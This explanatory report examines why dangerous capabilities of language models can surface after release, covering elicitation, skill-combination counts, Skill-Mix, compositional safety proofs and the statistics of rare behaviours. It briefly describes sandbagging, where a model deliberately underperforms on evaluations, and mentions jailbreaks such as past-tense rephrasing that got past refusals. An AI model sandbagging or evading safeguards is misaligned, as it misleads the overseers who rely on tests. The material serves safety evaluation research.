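# Dangerous AI capabilities found after release, and why skill combinations cannot all be tested beforehand

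## What skills, capabilities and pre-release tests are

Large language models are computer programs that learn from very large collections of text, and often of images, and can then answer questions, write software and operate other programs. Engineers choose the procedure by which a model learns, let it run, and then try the model out to see what it can do. Its abilities are therefore "discovered, not designed", as CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, puts it. Some of these abilities could help people do serious harm, so developers and outside bodies run pre-release tests to look for them before a model is made available. Users, people who built new software around a model, and more skilled testers have all found abilities in released models that earlier tests had missed or underestimated. This report calls this late discovery.

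According to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review with contributions from over 100 experts, reliable testing before release has become harder, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected. The report lists this among the main developments of the previous year.

### Skills and what they add up to

A skill is something a model can do, such as reading code or planning steps, that forms part of larger tasks. Composition means using several known skills together to do a task that none of them can do alone. In a harmless example, a model can pick out a hedge, a road and a strip of coast in a photograph, name the shrub in the hedge and the climates where it grows, and read maps. It might combine these skills to find where the photographer stood, using the shrub to narrow the region and the line of the road and coast to narrow it further. The set of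 skills a task needs is called a skill combination, and k is the number of skills in it, which is 3 in this example.

A model that has several skills may not combine them. For example, it can name a shrub correctly when someone asks about the shrub, yet not use the name when someone asks about the place. Much of the disagreement in this debate is about how dependably models combine skills.

A capability is what a model can achieve under stated conditions of prompting, tools and computing budget. Given one quick question, the model in the example may identify only the country. Given a tool for enlarging parts of the picture, a searchable map and an hour of computing time, it may identify the street. Both results accurately describe its capability, but they mean little unless the conditions are stated. Some researchers prefer a definition from psychological testing. *Capabilities Ain't All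 You Need* (2026) treats a capability as a hidden property of the system that explains and predicts its success across tasks, and *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) separates competence (having the capability) from performance (showing it). This approach is useful here because talk of late discovery often assumes that the capability existed before anyone saw it. But testers can only check performance under particular conditions, so the conditional definition is safer to work with.

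The conditions depend largely on the harness, the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and repeated calls. Many writers call it a scaffold. Elicitation is the effort to get a model's best performance through better prompts, a better harness, a bigger budget or fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller and more specific set of examples. For example, according to CSET, prompting models to think step by step makes them much better at mathematical tasks without further training. The elicitation gap is the difference between the performance a test measured and what the same model can do with better elicitation.

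A capability overhang is ability that released models already have but that nobody has yet brought out or put to use. One example was the mathematical ability that stayed hidden in models until someone tried step-by-step prompting.

Late discovery means finding new abilities in a model that people already have. This is different from the debate over "emergent capabilities", which is about what happens as developers build larger models. That debate is over whether abilities such as three-digit addition appear suddenly at some size or whether, as a group at Stanford claimed in 2023, the jump comes from scoring answers as right or wrong with no partial credit. Even an ability that grew smoothly during training could surprise people a year after release.

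A hazardous capability is one that could cause or materially contribute to serious harm, whether or not the model is inclined to use it. Working out where a holiday photograph was taken is usually harmless. The same combination of three skills becomes hazardous, with no change to the model, if the photograph shows the new home of someone who has fled a violent partner. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes the general point that even a narrow ability can matter a great deal once someone connects it to powerful systems or lets it influence an important decision.

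### Can it, will it, and what stops it

If someone asks a model to work out the address of a private house from a photograph and gets no address, there are three possible reasons. The model may lack the capability. It may have the capability but not the inclination (researchers mostly say "propensity"), meaning that it tends not to do this in similar situations. Or its developer may have added a safeguard, by training it to refuse such requests or putting a filter in front of it. These cases can look identical from the outside.

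A model's inclination to use a dangerous capability can change a great deal while the capability itself stays the same. *PropensityBench* (2025) measures what models would do if given dangerous tools, rather than what they can do. Two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, had propensity scores of 2.2 and 7.8 per cent under standard tests. Under pressure, scores for models that started this low rose to as much as 59.3 per cent. The paper also found that propensity was largely independent of general capability, so greater capability does not by itself make a model behave better.

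Safeguards are distinct from capabilities. In *FUSE*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested twelve commercial models on chemical and biological topics. They scored how much hazardous knowledge each model disclosed under direct questioning, how well its refusals withstood a persistent adversary, and how usable its answers were once it complied. Models with similar knowledge differed markedly in how well their refusals held up. Jin and colleagues group all three measures under "dangerous capability", meaning the power to help an ill-intentioned user progress towards harm. This grouping is sensible for a regulator comparing products, but it is poorly suited to studying capabilities discovered after release, because it treats a weak refusal and a strong ability as the same kind of thing.

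Song, Xue and colleagues (2025) note in *The Singapore Consensus* that people often discover unexpected capabilities, limitations and propensities only after deployment. Their example is a system that was found, after its release, to give bomb-making instructions. This is a serious failure, but mainly a failure of the safeguard, because somebody got round the model's refusal. The model could presumably have produced the text all along, and a tester working with a version that did not refuse would have seen it.

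The distinction between capability and inclination blurs when a model sandbags, meaning that it performs below its real capability on an evaluation. Its inclination then distorts the measurement of its capability, and testers who take the score at face value will record that the model is unable to do a task when it simply didn't do it.

### How a pre-release test runs

Testers begin by choosing a harm. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, does this in its public *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which sets the threshold at harm that kills or gravely injures thousands of people or costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. The company tracks three areas closely: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that speeds up AI research. To qualify for close tracking, a danger must be plausible, severe, measurable, new compared with the tools of about 2021, and either immediate or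 impossible to remedy. A danger that nobody yet knows how to test for therefore goes on a second list, for research, however bad it might be.

A threat model comes next. It describes how an AI model could contribute to the harm: who would use it, for which step, and what they could not have done without it. For the photograph case, it might describe a stalker with no special training who has one picture of a house and wants the address.

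From the threat model the testers build tasks. Here that is easy enough, a few hundred pictures of houses whose locations the testers know. For weapons it is not, since a fully realistic task could itself be dangerous to carry out, and testers often fall back on written questions. Bengio and colleagues warn that models can get multiple-choice questions right by shortcuts, which inflates the score. A more realistic design is the uplift study, which compares people who have the model with people who have only, say, the internet. Such studies are slow. CSET notes that researchers took almost a year after the release of GPT-4, an OpenAI model of 2023, to develop and run trials of whether it helped people plan biological attacks. (It did not seem to.)

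The testers then try to draw out what the model can do, which is called elicitation. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes OpenAI as saying that it tests with the highest system settings, the best scaffolds available at the time and a version of the model that almost never refuses. OpenAI says it also fine-tunes the model if it plans to release the weights (the numbers that make up the trained model, which let anyone run and alter it). The aim is to match what a capable attacker could get out of the model.

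The choice of scorer can change a test's result considerably. Jin and colleagues used a language model as judge and checked it against three human experts. The judge ranked the models similarly to the experts, but on a 100-point scale it scored them 23.8 points higher on resistance and 18.4 points higher on harm. They therefore use the judge to rank models, not to measure absolute risk.

Developers then compare the score with a threshold. OpenAI has two thresholds, "High" for models that could amplify existing routes to severe harm and "Critical" for models that could open new ones. Some developers also leave a safety margin between the measured capability and the level they judge dangerous, to allow for later gains. *Safety Security Framework* (2025), which is on the website of the testing organisation METR, includes such a margin.

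The last step is deciding what to do with the test results. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* requires sufficient safeguards before deployment for a High model, and during development as well for a Critical one. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, and the company's leadership makes the final decision. Astra, an OpenAI model of 2026, is an example of this process. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that in August the company could not rule out that the model had reached Critical in cybersecurity. It paused work on Astra that fell short of stricter security rules, and planned to have government agencies and independent organisations test the model before deployment. On 1 September, after more evaluations, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that the model did meet the Critical threshold "with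 the right tools and access". The finding is conditional, as a capability finding should be. The thresholds may also change, since OpenAI was by then rewriting the whole framework, as The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported.

According to CSET, evaluations can mostly show that a capability is present, not that it is absent. If a model correctly locates one obscure house and luck cannot explain it, the testers know it can do such things. But if it fails on fifty, they know only that it failed with their prompts and harness. OpenAI acknowledges this limit and treats any single round of elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling". In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critic writing as ailabwatch replies that the whole point was to get an upper bound. That seems right, because a decision to release rests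 on the claim that the model cannot do something. Tests support that claim only with a further argument that the testers tried hard enough and tried the right things.

### How testers miss a capability

The argument can fail because of an untested combination of skills. The testers checked that the model reads photographs and that it knows plants, but nobody set a task that needed both along with maps. When a model has many skills, testers cannot try every combination. Separate scores for each skill also do not show what the skills can do together because, according to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, several moderate abilities may support effective action when someone combines them in a suitable workflow.

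Weak elicitation is a different failure, in which testers set the right task but don't bring out the model's best performance. The model might fail because they asked for a one-line answer or gave it no way to enlarge the picture. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers report what AI can do, discusses an observation by Apollo Research, an organisation that evaluates models, that models which fail without tools or scaffolding often succeed with better elicitation. Undetected sandbagging also belongs in this category, because it keeps testers from seeing the model's best performance on the right task.

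Conditions can also change after a test. Even if the test was good when it was run, somebody may later connect the model to a new collection of street-level pictures, give it a hundred times the computing power, or fine-tune it on pictures of house fronts. Somebody may also publish a skill package, an installable bundle of instructions and code that extends an agent (a model that acts through tools over many steps). A skill in the sense above is something the model itself has learned, so a skill package is not one, despite its name.

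The three cases differ in whether a better tester could have found the capability with what existed on release day. If not, conditions changed. If so, the cause was weak elicitation if someone had set the model that task, and an untried combination if no one had. The distinction matters because the remedies differ. More effort on the same tasks helps against weak elicitation, and a safety margin offers some protection against changed conditions. Neither does much about an untried combination, because there is no measurement to improve or add a margin to. The word "overhang" also fits some cases better than others. A new harness that draws on skills the model already had uncovers an overhang, whereas fine-tuning that teaches the model something new adds to its skills.

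People still disagree about how often hazardous capabilities will be found only after release, and to what extent better testing could prevent this. One view is that such discoveries will continue because users and builders will always try more combinations, with better tools, than testers did. Another is that models are still too poor at combining skills for this to happen often. A third is that only a limited number of capabilities could cause severe harm, and that tests designed for those can catch them in time.

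## Why skill combinations cannot all be tested

The argument that dangerous combinations can slip past pre-release tests has three premises:

1. A capable model has so many skills that nobody can try every combination of them before release.
2. Models can perform combinations that they never met in training.
3. Tests of the parts, taken one at a time, do not settle whether the whole is safe.

If all three premises hold, a model can pass every test its developer runs and still have a hazardous capability that depends on a combination of skills nobody tried. The premises don't establish how often this happens.

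### How many combinations there are

Suppose a model has N skills and a task needs k of them together. The number of possible skill combinations is C(N,k), the number of ways to choose k things from N when their order does not matter:

C(N,k) = N × (N − 1) × … × (N − k + 1) / (1 × 2 × … × k)

*Skill-Mix* (Yu, Kaur and colleagues, 2023) uses a list of 1,000 skills to show how quickly the number of combinations grows. The exact counts are below, with the time it would take to test every combination at one test a second.

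| k | Skill combinations | Time at one test a second |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 499,500 | 6 days |
| 3 | 166,167,000 | 5 years |
| 4 | 41,417,124,750 | 1,300 years |
| 5 | about 8.3 trillion | 260,000 years |

A thousand machines working in parallel could test the sets of four in about sixteen months, at a cost of about $414 million if each test cost one cent. Sets of five would cost $83 billion. A large developer could afford to test pairs and triples under these assumptions, but they are optimistic, because a realistic test of an agent can take hours and somebody has to grade the result.

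Every pair in a short list of skills can be checked. *Advancing Clinical Genomic Analysis with a Skill-Centred Agent* (2026) describes an agent with 105 skills, which form 5,460 pairs. The agent's developers had a language model judge how closely the two skills in each pair were related and whether one depended on the other's output. Judging a pair this way takes much less work than testing the agent on a task that uses both skills. The same 105 skills form 4.8 million sets of four.

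The table also leaves out order, subject and tools. If the order in which a model uses four skills matters, each set has 24 versions, and the 41 billion sets become 994 billion sequences. If the subject also matters and there are 100 subjects, the total is 99 trillion. Ten tools that a user can each switch on or off multiply that by 1,024, to about 10^17. These larger figures are rougher than the first, because order often makes no difference and most tools are irrelevant to most tasks.

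Tests also have to be repeated when a skill is edited. *When Skills Fail to Compose* (2026) recommends retesting an edited skill on its original task, in its earlier combinations and in new ones, because an edit can silently change how the skill behaves elsewhere. In a list of 1,000 skills, each skill belongs to about 166 million sets of four.

The weak point in this arithmetic is N, because nobody has a list of a model's skills and 1,000 is just a round number. Skills also overlap. *Learning Composable Chains-of-Thought* (2025), which reuses the skill list from *Skill-Mix*, keeps only two of its five categories because the others overlap more. The logical skills, for example, overlap a good deal with the rhetorical ones. If 1,000 nominal skills were really 200 distinct ones, there would be only 65 million sets of four, which a developer could afford to test at one cent each. But there would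 still be 2.5 billion sets of five. Overlap therefore lets a developer test combinations that are larger by about one skill, and the first premise still holds.

### Combinations that models never saw

The number of combinations would matter much less if models could only repeat combinations from their training text. Models would then be incapable of most untested combinations, and a developer could, in principle, find out what a model could do by searching its training data. In 2021, the linguist Emily Bender and colleagues gave this view of language models its popular name, "stochastic parrots".

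Arora and Goyal (2023), in *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, give a theoretical reason to expect language models to do more than parrot their training text. They represent language as a graph with skills on one side and short pieces of text on the other. A line joins a skill to a text if a reader needs that skill to understand the text. One text is an old puzzle sentence about city councilmen who refuse demonstrators a permit "because they feared violence". To work out who "they" are, a reader has to resolve a pronoun, follow the word "because" and know something about councils and demonstrations. A multiple-choice question (who feared violence?) tests whether the reader understands. A model's competence on a skill is the share of such questions it answers correctly across all the texts that need the skill. Its competence on a set of k skills is the share it answers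 correctly across the texts that need all k.

Arora and Goyal assume that each text draws its skills at random. They then use random graph theory to show that if the model fails on a small share of texts, such as a tenth, those failures cannot be concentrated on many skills at once. Whichever texts the model fails on, most skills must have most of their texts outside the failing group.

Arora and Goyal extend the argument from single skills to pairs by joining texts two at a time and counting a joined text as a failure if the model fails on either half. This at most doubles the failure rate. But each joined text needs twice as many randomly chosen skills, which can equally be treated as random pairs. So if a larger model makes half as many errors, the theory guarantees for pairs what it guaranteed for single skills in the smaller model. Scaling laws are measured patterns in how prediction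 error falls as models and their training data grow. According to the laws Arora and Goyal use, a tenfold increase in scale roughly halves the avoidable part of the error. Ten times the scale therefore makes a model as good at pairs as the smaller model was at single skills, a hundred times does the same for sets of four, and a thousand times for sets of eight. In this sense, competence on combinations improves almost as fast as competence on single skills.

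They illustrate this with an example of 10,000 skills and a model that handles single skills well after training on ten billion tokens (words or parts of words). A successor trained on ten trillion tokens would be proficient in most sets of eight skills. There are more than 10^27 such sets, so even if every token displayed a different set, the training text would contain fewer than one in a hundred trillion of them.

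The result is striking, but it rests on several assumptions:

- The scaling laws have to hold.
- The model's mistakes on the multiple-choice questions have to track its mistakes in predicting text.
- Texts have to mix skills at random.
- The guarantee covers only texts of the kind the model trained on.

The last of these matters most here, since a hazardous task may well look unlike ordinary text. The theory also concerns understanding a text, which is easier than carrying out a plan. *An Information Theory of Compute-Optimal Size Scaling, Emergence, and Plateaus* (2024) instead models skills as a random graph, in which two skills combine only if a chain of links joins them. Such a graph stays in small fragments until the average skill has more than one link, and then a large connected group forms quickly. A model just below that point could have many skills but combine hardly any of them.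 So theory alone does not establish the second premise.

*Skill-Mix*, also from 2023, is the follow-up experiment. Arora and Goyal also worked on it, so it is not an independent check. Yu and colleagues listed 101 language skills, each with a Wikipedia entry or listing, and 100 uncommon topics. Each question gives a model k random skills and one random topic, and the model must write at most k − 1 sentences on that topic that show all k skills. In one example, the topic was duelling and the skills were metaphor, everyday physics, self-serving bias and statistical syllogism (reasoning from what is mostly true to a particular case). GPT-4 wrote as a duellist who called the fight a "dance with steel" (metaphor) and his victory as certain as a falling object (physics). He said he was nimble because most renowned duellists are (statistical syllogism), and that he could lose only if the ground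 was uneven (self-serving bias). The answer showed all four skills but used four sentences instead of the three allowed, which GPT-4 fixed when asked to check its work. The researchers took the test themselves at k = 4 and needed more than seven minutes per question.

A language model grades each text, giving one point for every skill shown correctly and one each for keeping to the topic, making sense and staying within the length limit. Each model gets three tries at a combination, and its best try counts. With GPT-4 as the grader, GPT-4 earned full marks on 94 per cent of pairs, 52 per cent of sets of four and 29 per cent of sets of six. A stricter version removed the most common skills and gave no credit for a skill that the text mentioned by name. On this version, GPT-4 scored 95 per cent on pairs, 48 per cent on sets of four, 12 per cent on sets of five and 8 per cent on sets of six.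 GPT-3.5-turbo, an earlier OpenAI model, scored 40 per cent on pairs and zero on sets of four.

GPT-4 might have remembered some of these combinations from its training text. Since OpenAI keeps that text secret, Yu and colleagues used a public collection called RedPajama as a stand-in and worked out how many combinations it could contain. Let p be the share of sentences that show an average skill, q the share on an average topic, and L the number of sentences. If skills and topics occur independently of one another, the expected number of sentences that show k particular skills on one particular topic is

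p^k × q × L

With upper estimates of 0.0144 for p, 0.0022 for q and 50 billion for L, the collection can contain at most 7 per cent of five-skill combinations (k = 5) and 0.1 per cent of six-skill combinations (k = 6), counting the topic as part of each combination. GPT-4 succeeded on about 12 per cent at k = 5, so more than a third of those successes must have been new. At k = 6 it succeeded on 8 per cent, so nearly all of those successes were new.

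The margin at k = 5 is small. Even a training text less than twice the size of RedPajama would eliminate it, and the 12 per cent comes from at most 100 combinations, so it could easily be off by several percentage points. The margin at k = 6 is eightyfold, which is large enough to withstand both problems. The independence assumption is a more serious concern because the researchers checked it only for pairs. If certain skills tend to appear together, the training text would contain more of the combinations than the formula allows.

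Without the topic in the formula, the estimate for k = 5 rises from 0.07 to about 31 sentences for each set of skills, and the estimate for k = 6 rises to 0.45, well above GPT-4's success rate. The calculation therefore does not rule out that GPT-4 had seen all of these skill sets before, though never in text about sewing or beekeeping. That would be a weaker kind of novelty than "unseen combinations" suggests, but it is still enough to worry a tester, because many hazardous tasks would require using a familiar set of skills in an unfamiliar setting.

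Controlling what a model learns allows a more direct test of whether it can combine skills it was not trained to use together. *Skill Neologisms* (2026) took a small open model with about three billion parameters and chose two *Skill-Mix* skills that it performed poorly. The experiment gave the model a new artificial word for each skill and trained each word separately on 300 examples that excluded the other skill. When a prompt then used both words, the model showed both skills in the same text with high accuracy, although nobody had trained it on the two together. This result covers only one pair of skills in one model, and *When Skills Fail to Compose* reports other combinations that fail. But the second premise requires only that some unseen combinations work, as this pair did.

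### Safe parts and unsafe wholes

Testers cannot rule out dangerous combinations by checking each capability separately, because capabilities that are safe on their own can be dangerous together. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) proves this with a tiny system that has two capabilities, u1 and u2, a forbidden capability, f, and a single rule that whoever has both u1 and u2 also gets f. An agent with only u1 cannot reach f, and neither can an agent with only u2, but the two agents together can. In the photograph case from the previous section, u1 might be the ability to recognise plants and buildings in a picture, u2 access to a searchable map, and f the address of someone in hiding.

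Spera grants that the mathematics is simple and that security specialists have dealt with such effects for decades. The result still matters because it means nobody can clear components one by one, join them and assume the whole is safe. The example also extends to larger sets. If f requires four capabilities at once, every single capability, pair and triple is safe. A tester who cleared all 166 million triples in the table would still not have ruled out a danger that requires four skills.

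The same framework contains a surprisingly cheap remedy. Spera calls it closure, and it works like this:

1. Start with the capabilities the agent has.
2. Look for rules whose conditions the agent now meets in full, and add what those rules produce.
3. Repeat until a round adds nothing.
4. Check whether anything forbidden is on the list.

Spera's worked example is a travel agent that starts with two capabilities, understanding a request and looking up the customer's profile. Once it understands the request, it can search for flights and hotels and check visas. The searches and the profile together let it find the best price. After five rounds of gaining capabilities this way, the agent has all twelve in the example. The last is a discounted package, which requires the flight booking, the hotel booking and the insurance together.

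The time this takes grows only in proportion to the size of the rule list, so an ordinary computer could handle a thousand capabilities and many thousands of rules in a moment. One run can also cover many combinations, because in this framework an extra capability never takes another away. If the full set of 1,000 is safe, every smaller set drawn from it is safe too, including all 41 billion sets of four. Someone who knows the rules therefore doesn't need to test each combination, just as nobody needs to test a pocket calculator on every pair of ten-digit numbers, because its designers know how it adds.

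Language models come with no such list, so not knowing the rules is as much a part of the problem as the number of combinations. It might also be the more tractable part, since research can help uncover the rules, while the number of combinations, C(1000,4), is fixed. Progress so far is modest, and Spera lists learning the rules from records of agents at work as an open problem. The paper's abstract states how many records would be enough, but that number grows as n^(2k) for n capabilities and rules with k conditions. With 1,000 capabilities and four conditions, it comes to 10^24, far more than the number of combinations. This is an upper limit, so fewer might be enough. A tester also cannot replace the 41 billion tests by giving a model all its tools at once, because real skills can interfere with each other, which the framework does not allow for.

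One of the paper's hardness results needs correcting. Spera defines a minimal unsafe set as an unsafe set that becomes safe when any one member is removed. A developer with a complete list of these sets could check any new combination against it. Spera claims that deciding whether a given set is minimal and unsafe is "coNP-complete", meaning that no fast method is known, and *Capability Safety as Datalog* (Spera, 2026) repeats the claim. This cannot be right as stated unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt, because the check is fast. For a set of five, one runs closure on the whole set and then once more with each member left out, which takes six quick runs. The number of minimal unsafe sets, however, can be very large. If a forbidden capability needs twenty ingredients and there are two ways to get each, just forty capabilities produce 2^20 such sets, over a million.

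A second theorem in the paper is false for the paper's own three-element example. The theorem implies that adding a capability to a larger collection never gains more than adding it to a smaller one. In the example, adding u2 to an empty collection gains one capability, but adding it to u1 gains two, u2 and f. Neither mistake affects the main result, which is easy to verify, but both are reasons to treat the rest of the paper with some care.

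Spera examined 900 multi-tool runs from two public benchmarks and found that 383 of them, or 42.6 per cent, contained at least one joint dependency, a step that needed several earlier results together. The rate was 47.4 per cent in the first benchmark and 36.5 per cent in the second. A program inferred the dependencies in the first, and two people checked a tenth of its output. The dependencies in the second came from the benchmark's own labels. Replication on two further benchmarks was still pending. Joint dependencies are thus common when agents use tools, and checking the safety of one link at a time will often give a wrong picture of what an agent is doing. But joint dependencies are not in themselves hazards; a flight booking that needs both a price and a visa check is one example. Spera has a commercial stake in the framework, as an employee of Minerva CQ and because a provisional patent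 covers the paper's methods.

Closure is quick to compute because its rules are simple. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (Franco and Gershenson, 2026) analyzes a harder case, in which tools can run arbitrary programs. Its agent is a fixed model connected to a general computer. In each round, the model has the computer run a program, reads the output and decides what to do next. Suppose an agent first runs some harmless program and, if that program ever finishes, runs a dangerous one. Predicting whether the agent is safe then requires predicting whether the harmless program finishes. This is the halting problem, and Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no general method can solve it. So no procedure can correctly predict, for every agent and every input, whether something dangerous will follow.

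Real agents have limited memory and time, so the question can be answered in principle. Franco and Gershenson prove that it is still "PSPACE-complete" even when the tester has a full description of the agent, which means every known method can take impossibly long on the worst cases. Those cases are contrived, and the theorem does not show that the agents people build are hard to check. It does show that giving a model a general computer is different from adding one more tool, because even full knowledge of the rules would no longer guarantee a quick answer.

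### What random tests can prove

Testers who cannot try every combination can try a random sample. This works very well for estimating averages but badly for rare events. Yu and colleagues note that a few hundred runs are enough to reliably estimate how often a model succeeds at *Skill-Mix*, however many combinations the test could draw from.

Suppose testers draw 10,000 sets of four at random from the 41 billion and find no hazard in any of them. If a share h of all the sets is hazardous, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − h)^10,000. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives

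h = 1 − 0.05^(1/10,000) ≈ 0.0003

The testers can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that at most about 0.03 per cent of the 41 billion sets are hazardous, which could still be as many as about 12 million. For sets of five, the same clean result would be consistent with as many as about 2.5 billion hazardous sets.

The limit falls only in proportion to the number of clean trials, so lowering it to 1,000 hazardous sets of four would require about 124 million clean trials. The calculation also assumes that a test never misses a hazard. With weak elicitation, a test might catch a hazardous combination only half the time, which would double the limit after 10,000 clean trials to about 25 million sets.

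The 12 million is the largest number of hazardous combinations that fits the clean result at the stated level of confidence, and zero fits even better. The combinatorial argument doesn't show that any untested combination is hazardous. The number of hazards is the number of combinations multiplied by the share that are hazardous, and the argument gives only the number of combinations. Most random sets of four skills are odd but harmless, like metaphor and everyday physics in a paragraph about duelling.

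Testers may be able to predict how a model will handle a combination of skills they have not tested. *SkillEval* (Arda, 2026) uses methods from educational testing to estimate a model's ability on each skill from its answers to existing benchmarks. The resulting profiles predict how the model will do on new questions more accurately than its average score does. If performance on combinations mostly follows from these profiles, testers can use them to choose which combinations to test, and several test designs try to do so. Some combinations of harmless parts are dangerous. In *When Safe Skills Collide* (2026), an automated scan raised warnings about pairs of skill packages that were each safe alone, and about 18 per cent of the warnings proved to be real. The scan cannot show the rate for pairs in general, because it picks out suspicious ones.

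A list of 1,000 skills would contain about 41,000 hazardous sets of four if one set in a million were hazardous, but probably none if the rate were one in a trillion.

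## The view that dangerous abilities will keep surfacing after release

People who expect dangerous abilities to keep surfacing after release argue that tests cannot show that a capability is absent, and that the public searches a released model far longer, and with better tools, than any tester could. They don't claim to know what share of skill combinations is dangerous.

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) sets out an early version of this view, which it calls the unexpected capabilities problem. It argues that dangerous capabilities "can arise unpredictably and undetected", both during development and after release. They are hard to predict because particular abilities, such as unscrambling words or answering questions in Farsi, can improve suddenly even though a model's overall error falls smoothly as developers add data and computing power. They are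 also hard to detect because nobody can test every task a model might be good at. The paper acknowledges that researchers dispute the sudden jumps, but its argument does not depend on them.

### How models gain abilities after release

Anderljung and colleagues compare a model to a carpenter, whose abilities depend partly on her tools. They list five techniques that bring new abilities out of models already in use:

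| Technique | What someone does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Trains the model further on data from one task | Training on labelled examples of propaganda, so that the model can detect it |
| Chain-of-thought prompting | Tells the model to work through a problem in steps | Adding a short instruction to think step by step after a question |
| External tools | Lets the model use other software while it answers | A calculator and a search engine, which make a model much better at some tasks |
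| Automated prompt engineering | Has a model write many prompts and keeps the best | Showing a model the inputs and outputs of a task and asking what the instruction was |
| Foundation model programs | Builds the model into a larger program in a standard way | LangChain, a framework for writing such programs |

Only the two prompting techniques clearly bring out abilities that a tester could have found on release day. Fine-tuning can add new skills, and tools and programs may depend on software that did not exist at release. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023) adds that a model might later use newer models as tools, which no tester could try in advance.

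All five techniques support the claim that test results go out of date, but the examples are harmless. Anderljung and colleagues wrote in 2023 that the models then in use did not yet appear to have capabilities that posed severe risks to public safety. Their warning about danger was therefore a forecast, based largely on harmless surprises. Models have since come closer to posing such risks. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, a research agenda with more than 100 contributors, several developers report that their evaluations can no longer rule out a high risk of biological misuse.

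### Why a test gives only a lower bound

Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, argues that developers cannot feasibly test for every relevant capability, so people discover some capabilities long after release. The number of skill combinations is one reason to agree with him. He adds that developers may never test for a given capability, that laboratory results may not carry over to the real world, and that the people who interpret the results are often the people who built the model and want to release it.

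A deeper problem would remain even if developers chose their tests well and read them honestly: as OpenAI acknowledges, the result would still be only a lower bound. Let p(e) be a model's success rate at some task under one method of elicitation e, meaning a particular choice of prompt, tools and budget. Let E be all the methods that anyone could use, and T the ones that testers tried. Then

highest p(e) in T ≤ highest p(e) in E

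A test measures the left side, but safety depends on the right side. T is fixed once testing ends, while E keeps growing as people invent new methods.

Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that testers have no principled way to tell how close they have come to a model's best performance. A new harness can raise the same model's score on a set of cybersecurity tasks more than tenfold. They also point to in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from material in its prompt. A model that narrowly fails at every part of a dangerous task may look safe, yet learn the missing parts from a few examples that a user supplies.

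People who hold this view conclude that failing to find a capability is not, on its own, strong evidence that the model lacks it, because the strength of that evidence depends on how good the search was. If testers think there is a 10 per cent chance that a model has a hazardous capability, and their tests would find it nine times out of ten, a clean result lowers the chance to about 1 per cent. If their tests would find it only half the time, the chance falls to about 5 per cent. A clean result can therefore be quite informative, but only to someone who knows how often the tests find a capability that is present, and developers rarely have a good estimate of that.

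Barnett and Thiergart make an exception for misuse by people, because testers then only have to find the abilities that attackers could get out of a model. Testers have some advantages over attackers, such as versions of the model that don't refuse and the freedom to fine-tune it, though they lose these if someone publishes or steals the weights. They can probably find more than amateurs can, but perhaps not more than a state with a large budget and its own specialists. Barnett and Thiergart think that testers could meet this standard in principle but do not meet it now. Meeting it also wouldn't help with a model that acts on its own, since such a model might use abilities that no human had managed to bring out.

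Much of this is now widely accepted. Bengio and colleagues warn that risks are not necessarily low just because testers find none, since bugs often escape red teams (people who attack a system to find its weaknesses), especially if the teams have little access or money. The 2026 Singapore agenda makes the stronger claim that current tests are "not yet sufficient to rule out a given harmful capability". The word "yet" implies that better tests might be sufficient, but Barnett and Thiergart think no amount of extra effort will produce an upper bound on capabilities while testers judge them from behaviour alone.

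The examples in both documents support late discovery less strongly than the documents' statements do, because the examples mainly show safeguards failing rather than new capabilities being discovered. Bengio and colleagues cite harmful requests that got past a model's safety training when someone rephrased them in the past tense. The Singapore agenda cites a competition that produced over 60,000 successful attacks on the guardrails of 19 AI systems.

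### The arithmetic of search

Users also make far more attempts than testers. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, note that test sets usually contain hundreds or thousands of queries, while models in public use handle billions a day. If an ability shows with probability p on each attempt, the chance of seeing it at least once in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^n

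If an ability appears once in 100 million attempts, there is about a 1 per cent chance of seeing it in a million test runs. With a billion uses a day, it would appear about ten times daily.

| How often the ability shows | Chance of seeing it in a million test runs | Expected appearances in a billion daily uses |
|---|---|---|
| Once in 10,000 attempts | almost 100% | 100,000 a day |
| Once in a million | 63% | 1,000 a day |
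| Once in 100 million | 1% | 10 a day |
| Once in 10 billion | 0.01% | 1 every ten days |

Testers would need about 300 million runs to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing the ability that appears once in 100 million runs. The public does that many runs in roughly seven hours.

A single appearance of a dangerous ability can matter a great deal if an unusual prompt produced it, because the user can reuse the prompt and share it, and the ability may then appear nearly every time. A lucky answer to an ordinary prompt matters much less, unless the user can recognise that the answer is right.

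The calculation wrongly assumes that users' attempts are like independent draws from the same pool as the testers' attempts. Many users ask for the same things, so a billion uses contain far fewer than a billion different attempts. Most uses also have nothing to do with the ability in question. Suppose only one use in a million is an attempt at the relevant kind of task, and the model succeeds at such tasks once in 100 million attempts. At a billion uses a day, the public would make 1,000 relevant attempts a day and would need about 270 years, on average, to see one success. Testers who ran that kind of task a million times would match nearly three years of the public's relevant attempts. Users therefore have the advantage mainly when testers did not think of the task, because testers who can name the danger may be able to test for it more times than users attempt it.

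Motivated experts, on the other hand, search much more efficiently than they would by making independent random attempts. Suppose a task has four stages with 100 options at each, and only one option per stage works. A random attempt succeeds once in 100 million times. Someone who can tell after each stage whether it worked needs at most 400 attempts, because they can solve the stages one at a time. Real tasks are seldom this tidy, but experts do build on partial successes and share what they learn. Professional testers can search in the same way, but they have to stop and report before release, while everyone else can continue for as long as the model is in use.

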